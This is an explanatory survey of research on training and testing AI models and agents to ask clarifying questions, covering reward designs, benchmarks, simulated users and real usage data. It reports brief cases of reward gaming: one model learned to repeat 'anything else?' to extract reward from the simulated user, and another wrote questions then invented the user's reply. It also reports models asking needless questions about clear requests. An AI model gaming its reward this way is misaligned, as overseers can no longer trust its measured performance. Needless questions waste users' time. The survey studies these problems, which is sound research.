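Many requests take more than one exchange to settle. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. To estimate that effect, they have GPT-4o-mini play the user and simulate several ways the conversation could continue. Each continuation gets a score:

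score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success is scored by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, to a maximum of 1, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the continuations. Looking two turns ahead balanced results and computing time well.

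One of their examples is a request for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote a program that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words such as "the", although the user hadn't asked for either. After training, the model first asked about such choices and then wrote a program that passed every test.

A judge rating the helpfulness of each first reply preferred the unrequested program. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored clearly higher only when the replies were evaluated using simulated continuations of the conversation. This is a single example, but it shows the mechanism Zhang and colleagues had proposed.

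Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model under a prompt that encouraged questions. They report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the best alternatives. The absolute gains are smaller, with accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the pass rate on programming tasks rising from 11.0% to 13.0%.

The study with real people is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the prompted model asked the same questions "over and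 over". The trained model also sometimes asked for information that people had already given.

### Rewarding each question

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds a reward for each question and another for deciding correctly whether to ask. Its method, CIGAsk, trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4o plays the user.

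The main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In one example, the simulated user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user meant 2019, so the right answer was 73,260. A model guided only by a prompt asked for more context, and the user repeated the request. The model then answered 131,028, having wrongly combined figures from the table. After training with CIGAsk, the model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly.

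The reward for a question is based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

question reward = 0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)]

Suppose the model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.25 without the user's reply and 0.75 after learning that the user meant 2019. The log probability rises by ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, and the question's reward is 0.3 times that, or 0.33. The request for more context leaves the probability at 0.25, so its reward is zero. The method limits the change in log probability to between −0.5 and 2 nats, so rewards range from −0.15 to 0.6.

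The probabilities come from a copy of the model that is frozen during training. When Li and colleagues used the current version of the model instead, the reward changed along with the model and training largely failed. The model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% with the frozen copy.

This reward can't teach a model when to ask, because it gives no signal in conversations where the model doesn't ask a clarifying question. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the user's question as ambiguous. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus. The final answer earns up to 1 point for accuracy.

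| User's question | What the model does | Accuracy | Question reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 | none | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | none | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
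| Clear | Asks and learns nothing, then answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

These totals only indicate which behaviour the method favours, because it rescales the question reward separately before combining it with the rest.

The next table shows results on PACIFIC for the model with 7 billion parameters. F1 here measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

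| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without either added reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the question reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
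| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Prompting alone worked badly. When the model could choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, and forcing it to ask every time made its answers worse than not asking.

Much of CIGAsk's advantage over prompting has little to do with questions, though. Training on example conversations raised F1 to 0.581, although the resulting model never asked anything. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone raised it to 0.683, and that model asked few questions. Adding the bonus and the question reward raised F1 by about another 0.11. The bonus mainly makes the model ask, and the question reward makes its questions more useful. Without the bonus, the model's questions failed roughly twice as often, in many cases because it wrote a question and then made up the user's reply.

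The same method also beat prompting on two other datasets, with separate training on each. On ambiguous search queries, 51.1% of answers were exactly right after training, compared with 7.6% with the prompt to choose.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 by about 0.09, more than removing the question reward did, though some of that drop may be chance.

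### Questions for software and customer-service agents

CIGAsk needs a known right answer, which many tasks don't have. A software problem can have many valid solutions, and checking one can require an agent to work through dozens of steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) thought running the agent for every set of questions during training would take too many resources, so they studied which properties make a question useful and rewarded those directly.

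When one study removed information from real software problem reports, an agent's success rate at fixing the problems fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages and similar evidence of the failure appeared to lower the rate most, although the differences between types of information weren't statistically certain. The study also found that people can more easily answer questions about things they can see or run. A user can share an error message but probably doesn't know the internal state of a cache manager.

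Their reward is the average of four scores assigned by a language model. The scores measure whether the report already answers the questions, whether the questions are specific to the problem, whether the user could answer them, and whether they ask for information that matters for a fix. Questions that do badly on an early score get zero for the later ones, so the model being trained can't earn points by asking for facts already in the report.

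The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with a separate agent writing the code.

| Questions from | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model and GPT-5 solved about the same number of problems, differing by only three reports, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. Even so, a user with the full report could have answered only about 37% of its questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the score for answerable questions from training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions at all. They think unanswerable questions distract the agent as well as waste the user's time.

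*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers customer-service agents and uses a reward much closer to CIGAsk's. This reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of a written statement of the user's full goal. Neither method needs a critic, a second model that learns to estimate the value of each step.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for a grey leather pair and pay with a gift card. Asking how she wants to pay raises the average log-probability of each token in the goal from −3.265 to −2.615. The reward is the increase, 0.65, which makes each token about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking her to confirm that she still wants the grey pair lowers the average to −3.319, for a reward of −0.05. Asking nothing earns zero, so training does not favour questions that are likely to be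 useless.

Deng and colleagues trained a small 1.7-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate agent. Average task success across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them. For the agent they studied most closely, training reduced questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised success from 14.9% to 17.8%. That agent reached only 18.0% when the simulated user explained everything at the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further. The tests covered only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so these gains represent few tasks.

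A reward based on another model's ratings of the questions did worse, with an average success rate of 13.2%, below the 15.4% the agent achieved without asking any questions. A model can rate a question as sensible even when asking it doesn't get the agent any information it needs.

The information-gain reward also failed at first. The simulated user revealed part of its goal whenever the model asked whether there was anything else, so the model learned to repeat that question. Deng and colleagues then changed the simulated user to answer vague questions with "No, that's all", which forced the model to ask about something specific.

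Unlike CIGAsk, their method calculates the reward with the current version of the model, and training was stable. The poor result Li and colleagues got with a changing model may therefore be specific to their setup.

### When several answers would do

A reward based on one right answer can teach a model to look for a preference that the user doesn't have. Suppose a user asks for any desert animal and the dataset records "camel" as the right answer. The model gives "camel" a probability of 0.40. It asks whether the animal should have a hump, the simulated user says yes, and the probability rises to 0.95. The log probability rises by about 0.87 nats, so CIGAsk's question reward would be 0.26, although a scorpion would have satisfied the user just as well.

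CIGAsk's bonus offsets this if the dataset labels the request as clear, but such labels are often unreliable for requests with several right answers. Zhang and colleagues' method uses no such label, and one of their datasets includes questions whose recorded answers differ only in format. If the method treats two ways of writing a date as the answers that two different users expect, it can favor asking about the date format.

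A better reward would give full credit for any acceptable answer. The direct answer would then get the highest score, so a question could at best tie with it, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the direct answer.

Requests for images allow a partial test, because many pictures can fit the same description. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* starts with a detailed description, hides some of the details and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the model's final description. If the model recovers three of four hidden details, the reward is 0.75, and any image with those three details earns the same reward.

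In a preregistered study, 76 people used the original and trained models in 456 sessions. The trained model helped them match a reference image more closely, and it asked fewer questions and took less time. This is good evidence that training a model with a simulated user can make it more helpful to real users.

But the participants had an image to match, so every detail had a correct value. Someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast may not care what wood the table is made of. The reward would still count the wood as missing information if it was in the original description. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which rewards a model for covering a checklist of missing points, also depends on what the checklist includes. If simulated users sometimes replied "I don't mind", questions about such details would be worthless, and the model could learn to ask fewer of them.

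Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, let the model guess, ask or cover several interpretations in one reply. The reward includes explicit costs:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the model receives the values of α and β with each request. One of their ambiguous questions asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. Suppose the two readings are equally likely and naming both totals takes eight extra words. The scores below don't count the words that every reply needs.

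| Cost per question | Cost per word | Guess | Ask | Give both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 80 | 92 |
| 20 | 8 | 50 | 80 | 36 |
| 60 | 8 | 50 | 40 | 36 |

The best response in the first row is to give both totals. In the second it is to ask a question, and in the third it is to guess. A high penalty per word might suit a voice assistant, because long spoken replies are tiresome.

Even strong models failed to adapt to these costs from a prompt alone. After training, Gemma 2 9B adapted, even to costs it hadn't seen. Somebody still has to choose the costs, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behaviour to later work. They also treat all interpretations as equally likely in training, which would make the model too reluctant to guess in cases like Rochester.

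### Questions about clear requests

Training can lead a model to ask about a larger share of ambiguous requests simply because it asks about more requests of every kind. The table shows how often several trained models asked about each kind.

| Model | Test | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | Conversations about a text | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| The same model after Wu and colleagues' training | Conversations about a text | 52.8% | 27.7% |
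| Gemma 2 9B with Berant and colleagues' method | PACIFIC | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B with CIGAsk | PACIFIC | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with CIGAsk | PACIFIC | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Wu and colleagues trained their model on programming tasks, and it also asked more questions when tested on a different kind of task, conversations about a text. But the number of questions roughly tripled for clear requests as well as ambiguous ones.

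CIGAsk's results depend heavily on the starting model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma with the same method, but Qwen asked for clarification on clear questions more than eight times as often as Gemma. On datasets it hadn't trained on, the Qwen version asked for clarification on only 5.6% of trivia questions and 9.4% of search queries, and its direct answers were about as accurate as before training. Some of these requests for clarification were justified, such as when it asked which year the user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

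Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model asked no questions about one software problem, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. However, every report in that test was missing information, so the results don't show how often the model would ask questions about a complete report.

How often a model asks for clarification of clear requests matters more when most requests are clear. About 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 such questions, the Qwen version of CIGAsk would ask clarifying questions about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The Gemma version would ask clarifying questions about 130 of the ambiguous ones and 26 of the clear ones, so one in six would be unnecessary.

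## Workflow agents given incomplete instructions

A workflow agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps between the instruction and the result, opening files, running programs and sending messages with little supervision. A wrong guess in a chat usually produces one bad reply, but a wrong guess early in a workflow can spoil everything that follows before anyone looks at the output. Clarifying questions are also more disruptive than in a chat, because the work may stop until someone interrupts what they are doing to reply.

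*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this trade-off. The AI company Scale AI published the method, Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, in February 2026. The researchers remove details from complete instructions and observe what agents do with the rest. Because they have the original instructions, they can check whether a missing detail mattered and whether a question recovered it.

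### Taking details out of a task

The tasks come from three existing tests: TheAgentCompany, which consists of office work in a simulated software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software; and MCP-Atlas, which requires an agent to choose among many connected tools. Pu and colleagues kept tasks that agents could do with full instructions, so that a later failure would probably come from the missing detail. Agents rarely finished the office tasks fully, so the researchers kept those on which agents passed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

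They removed four kinds of detail:

| Kind | Instruction with the detail missing | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarise, for whom and at what length |
| Constraint | "List top customers." | What makes a customer "top" |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

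In one office task, an agent has to work out every employee's earnings for April from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save them in a new spreadsheet. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first marks the details that could be removed. It gives each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would go with the wrong value) and another for guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right value). The two scores set the detail's priority:

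priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of the attendance file has a criticality of 1, because using the wrong file would make the whole payroll wrong. Its guessability is 0.5, because an agent might find the file by listing the folder's contents. Its priority is therefore 0.5. A required name for the new spreadsheet could have a priority of 1, because nothing in the folder would reveal it.

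The model then rewrites the instruction to mention only "the attendance file" and records the question a good agent should ask: "Which attendance file should I use?" Finally, an agent attempts the shortened task several times.

If April's file is the only one in the folder, the agent will probably succeed every time. If there is a file for each month, the agent may choose the right one only sometimes, or never. The same omission can therefore be harmless or cause serious failures depending on what is in the folder, so judging its effect requires running the task, not just reading the instruction.

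Another version of the payroll task omits the instruction to calculate total earnings but still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. The agent is expected to ask, "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?" Most payroll managers would think the answer was clear from the column heading.

How a detail is removed also affects the result. For example, one formatting task specifies sky-blue header cells and gives the exact colour code. LHAW can delete the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". In a comparison on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 29.6% of tasks when details were deleted, but on only 19.2% when vague phrases such as "the file" replaced them. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents often make a confident assumption about a vague phrase, whereas a missing detail is easier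 to notice. They used only deletion for the final set of tasks.

Someone who asks for "an appropriate color" has arguably left the choice to the agent, so the instruction isn't missing anything. A test that accepts only sky blue would then fail many acceptable spreadsheets. Scoring research agents against one hidden intention causes the same problem.

### Sorting tasks by what agents do

Pu and colleagues sorted the shortened tasks by the results of repeated attempts, usually three:

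- If every attempt fails, the missing detail is "outcome-critical".
- If at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end differently, the task is "divergent".
- If every attempt succeeds, the task is "benign", because agents can infer the missing detail.
- If the attempts all fail the original test but complete a different, valid task, it is a "new task".

In a benign example, the original instruction was to write a job description for a new graduate software engineer. The researchers shortened it to "Write a job description", and agents passed both checkpoints every time.

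The formal definitions of the first and last classes overlap. Let c be the number of successful attempts and |S| the number of different end results:

outcome-critical: c = 0

new task: c = 0 and |S| = 1

Every new task therefore also meets the definition of outcome-critical. Suppose "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". Three agents might all return the full list and fail the original test, although they did exactly what the instruction said. Three agents that got stuck at the same early step would also have no successes and a single end result, without completing anything.

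A model judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, separates these cases. It reads the shortened instruction and the agents' final responses and decides whether all the agents reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the task as written. It must reject the answer if the agents relied on any connection that the instruction did not spell out.

Even a perfect judge could not tell from the request "Find me all users" whether a real user had forgotten to give an age range. LHAW avoids this problem by discarding the new tasks, which were 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

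The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose roughly these proportions, so the counts don't indicate how often real instructions omit something critical.

A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that an agent always fails. An agent that guesses right one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas without asking anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. The outcome-critical class describes how certain agents did in the sorting trials, and a different agent may not need the missing detail.

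### What agents gained by asking

The main experiment used five models, all released between September and December 2025. Each model attempted the variants with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user that had the original instruction. The table shows the results for the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, can ask | Trials with a question | Gain per question, in points |
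|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Missing details cut every model's success rate by about half or more, and asking questions recovered much of the loss. Opus 4.5 gained 31 successes by asking, 28 of them on the 50 outcome-critical variants, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%. It already completed 90% of the benign variants without asking, so it had little room to improve on them.

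The kind of missing detail also mattered. Opus 4.5 completed 11 of the 12 variants (92%) that lacked some context, but only 37% of those that lacked a constraint. An agent can often work out what a term means from its surroundings, but a spending limit or cut-off date may be known only to the user.

GPT-5.2 asked clarifying questions in 97% of trials and gained the least per question. Both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 improved by 32 points, but Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 attempts, while GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480.

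However, an agent can have a low average gain per question without asking too much. Suppose a first question saves 10 minutes of work, a second saves 4, and each takes 2 minutes to answer. Asking both lowers the average saving from 10 minutes to 7, but the second question is still worth asking. An agent can also get a high average by asking too rarely. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model in any of the three tests, but it asked in only 18% of trials and improved by just 4.8 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

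Pu and colleagues measured the benefit and the number of questions separately, and left weighing the two to later work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that weighs them before asking each question.

The experiment counts the best of three attempts, which inflates the scores of agents that guess. If a request has three equally likely readings and an agent picks one at random each time, at least one of three attempts will be right about 70% of the time, but a user who gets only one attempt has a one-in-three chance. Clarifying questions may therefore help real users more than the table suggests.

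The researchers also told the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few users give such a warning, so the high rates of clarifying questions show what agents do when they already suspect that information is missing.

A model judge also assessed the questions. It most often faulted them for bundling several questions into one message, and it criticised the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked any. That may be too harsh, because one message with three questions interrupts a person once instead of three times. Asking too little seems more serious, since the judge found this fault in 26% of all trials with questions and in 48% of those that failed.

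### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time is scarce. They gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas with each. The descriptions were of a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, a standard user working on other things but available, and a very busy executive who did not want to be disturbed over minor details.

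| Description of the user | Questions | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |
| Standard user | 241 | 63.1% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

Without questions, the agent passed 39.3% of checkpoints. The returns from asking more questions diminish quickly. Going from the executive's 124 questions to the 186 asked with no description added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added 2.3. If each answer takes two minutes, those 80 questions would take a supervisor 2 hours and 40 minutes across the 300 runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a failed checkpoint is.

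The agent also made its largest cuts to the less useful questions. It asked about once per trial on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor, and about once every four or five trials on benign tasks with the executive.

But the descriptions told the agent when to ask, as well as how valuable the user's time was. The supervisor's included "Do not guess", and the executive's told the agent to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. The test shows that Sonnet 4.5 can follow a rule about when to ask, but not that the agent could work out such a rule from the user's calendar or a run of curt replies.

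### Noticing missing information in software tasks

An agent that hasn't been warned that its instructions may be incomplete must first notice that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this on 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged sufficiently complete. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each report, leaving out much of the detail, especially code and error messages. The agents received either version at random and could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full report. A good agent would ask questions only when given a shortened report.

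Five of the six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the sixth, Qwen 3 Coder, came out in July 2025. The table compares a neutral prompt, which allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, with one that described questions as critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asked about short reports | Neutral: asked about complete reports | Strong: asked about short reports | Strong: asked about complete reports |
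|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models could reliably tell incomplete reports from complete ones. Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% of its decisions correct under the strong prompt. Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, made DeepSeek-V2 ask less, and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. A developer therefore can't rely on one instruction to make every model ask at the right times, which is a reason to train agents to do it.

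In a separate test, the researchers required the agents to ask clarifying questions. Every model then solved more problems from the shortened reports, with a relative improvement of up to 74%, but still did worse than with the full reports. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of the success rates they had with full reports, while the more capable Sonnet 4 reached only 61%.

Asking more questions did not necessarily help more. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and solved 46% of the problems, while Sonnet 4 asked about four and solved 42%. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder tended to ask right away. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway, and it solved 40% of those problems, compared with 48% of the rest.

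The value of a question also depends on what the agent can discover alone. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of problems when it learned where the files were and 5% when it didn't, while Sonnet 4 solved 47% and 44%. The agents chose when to ask for locations, so the problems in the two groups may differ. The pattern still makes sense, because a capable agent can find the right file without help but can't discover by searching how the user wants the program to behave.

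Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real vague reports contain more code fragments, error messages and half-finished sentences than the shortened ones. Most of the models failed to recognise even the more heavily stripped versions as incomplete, so they would probably do no better on real reports, where a few technical details can make an incomplete request look thorough.

The test also treats every shortened report as requiring a clarifying question. Some probably lacked only details that didn't affect the repair, in which case an agent was right to proceed without asking.

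### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem. Its test, Ask2Decide, appeared in November 2026 and has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts or trucks to routes. The agent gets a short request and outdated records. Another participant, the operator, has a few notes about what is different today. Software that finds the best possible plan then calculates which of those notes matter.

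In one task, an agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to minimise the total distance. In the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 also has an earlier deadline, at 10:40. The two changes seem equally important, but only the one for vehicle 1 affects which plan is best. Tang and colleagues call a harmless look-alike, such as the change for vehicle 2, a twin.

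They score each plan by its loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The importance of an unknown fact is then the loss that remains possible even with the safest plan:

regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it does not)

An agent that knows only the records can't tell whether the 10:00 deadline applies. If it ignores the deadline and the deadline applies, the plan fails completely. If it plans for the deadline and the deadline doesn't apply, the route is at least 35% longer than necessary. Planning for the deadline is safer, so the regret is about 0.35. For vehicle 2's deadline the regret is zero, because the same plan is best whether or not that deadline applies.

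A change in costs can lower profit without changing the best plan. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. Asking about the price could not have saved any of that money, so the regret is zero. A change in the price of maltose does change the best blend, so its regret is positive.

The importance of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In the two-vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride has no effect on its own, but its regret is 0.14 once the agent knows the other notes. The regret of vehicle 1's deadline instead falls from 0.35 to less than 0.01. An agent that considers each question separately could therefore overlook the ride limit.

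Regret doesn't account for probability, unlike the value of a question, so a fact can have high regret and still be so unlikely that asking about it wastes the operator's time.

Tang and colleagues tested four models and had a simulated operator answer their questions. Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice.

| Model | Questions per task | Learned facts that change the plan | Learned twins | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
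|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that change the plan and 32–41% of the twins, the matched facts that don't. This slight preference for the important facts disappeared on the largest group of harder tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

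Poor planning explains only part of the failures. When the agents received all the facts at the start, 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask for missing facts. These models are much newer than those in the other two experiments, so the problem persists in better models.

Comparing only the final plans obscures much of the difference in how much the models asked. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no clarifying questions, but it could infer from a rejection that something was wrong, and its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. That might be acceptable in an office that can reject a draft without consequences, but if a driver has already set off, the first plan has to be right.

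The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents, because an agent may have to ask about a detail to find out whether it matters. Vehicle 2's return deadline of 10:40 didn't change the plan, but a deadline of 9:30 might have. Even an ideal agent would therefore learn some twins. It should still learn them less often than these agents did, because it could use the planning software to test which deadlines leave little room for change and ask about those first.

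The operator also answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. Without that rule, an agent could get every note with a single question. Deng and colleagues changed their simulated customer for the same reason. But a real dispatcher asked "Is anything different today?" might well mention the broken-down truck. The rule therefore helps the test measure whether an agent can identify what matters, but makes it a poorer measure of how easily the agent could learn the same facts at work.

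### People answer differently from simulated users

All of these experiments use language models to play the user, and Tang and colleagues offer the strongest evidence against taking the simulated replies at face value. They had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, then compared the people's 321 replies with those of an ordinary simulated operator, a language model with the same notes and rules.

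The people wrote shorter replies than the simulated operator, averaging 24 characters against 35. The largest difference came after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to such plans, people rejected the plan or gave a hint but left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's replies. For example, a person might write "no, that won't work" where the simulated operator would write that vehicle 1 has to be back by ten.

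Tang and colleagues cite other comparisons in which simulated users were also too cooperative and made agents look more successful. For its office tasks, *LHAW* instructs the simulated user to find and supply the exact values missing from the shortened instruction. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones.

However, the 43% figure applies to reactions to a wrong plan. In *LHAW* and *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user mainly answers questions, and the people in Tang and colleagues' study disclosed slightly more per reply overall than the simulated operator did (an average of 1.36 notes, compared with 1.24). The agent's first plans were unworkable in 33% of cases with people and 48% with the simulation. For final plans, the figures were 8% and 6%, so the simulation made the agent's task harder before the first plan and easier afterwards.

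The researchers also let participants consult the facts and get hints about which note a question concerned, so that they could answer as readily as an expert. Real users forget things, misunderstand questions and are sometimes unavailable, so the study may understate how much harder it is to learn from people than from a language model.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator. It chooses at random whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, at rates that match people's behaviour, and then a language model writes the reply. It withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate. They tested one agent on 24 tasks with both simulated operators. With the more realistic one, 16 first plans and 4 final plans were unworkable, compared with 14 and 3 with the other. Differences this small could be due to chance. So far, the evidence that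 simulated users reply unrealistically is much stronger than the evidence that this changes agents' scores.

The finding matters more for agents that act first and expect the user to correct them. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a later correction made questions less necessary. But if nearly half of real corrections amount to "that's wrong", the agent will often have to guess again or ask after all. The agent can make this less likely by stating its assumptions. A user who sees "I assumed vehicle 1 can return at 11:40" knows what to correct, whereas a user who sees only the finished timetable may notice only that it won't work.

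### Questions in everyday use

Records of real use avoid the problem of simulated users, though they don't show what the user had in mind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The analysis of questions used 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption reprinted by MarketNews. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, a result also reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A blog summary by Cosmic, a software company, says that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

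A sensible rule for when to ask would produce this increase with complexity, since complex tasks leave more unspecified and a wrong guess wastes more work. An agent that simply got stuck more often on complex tasks would also produce it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the rates alone don't show whether a given question was worth the interruption.

*How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Darwin AI's summary of the same research, lists the most common reasons Claude stopped. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Vague requests, the focus of the experiments, therefore prompt a fairly small share of the questions in practice. An agent often faces a choice of approaches when the request is clear and several outputs would be acceptable, so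 it could sometimes pick one itself.

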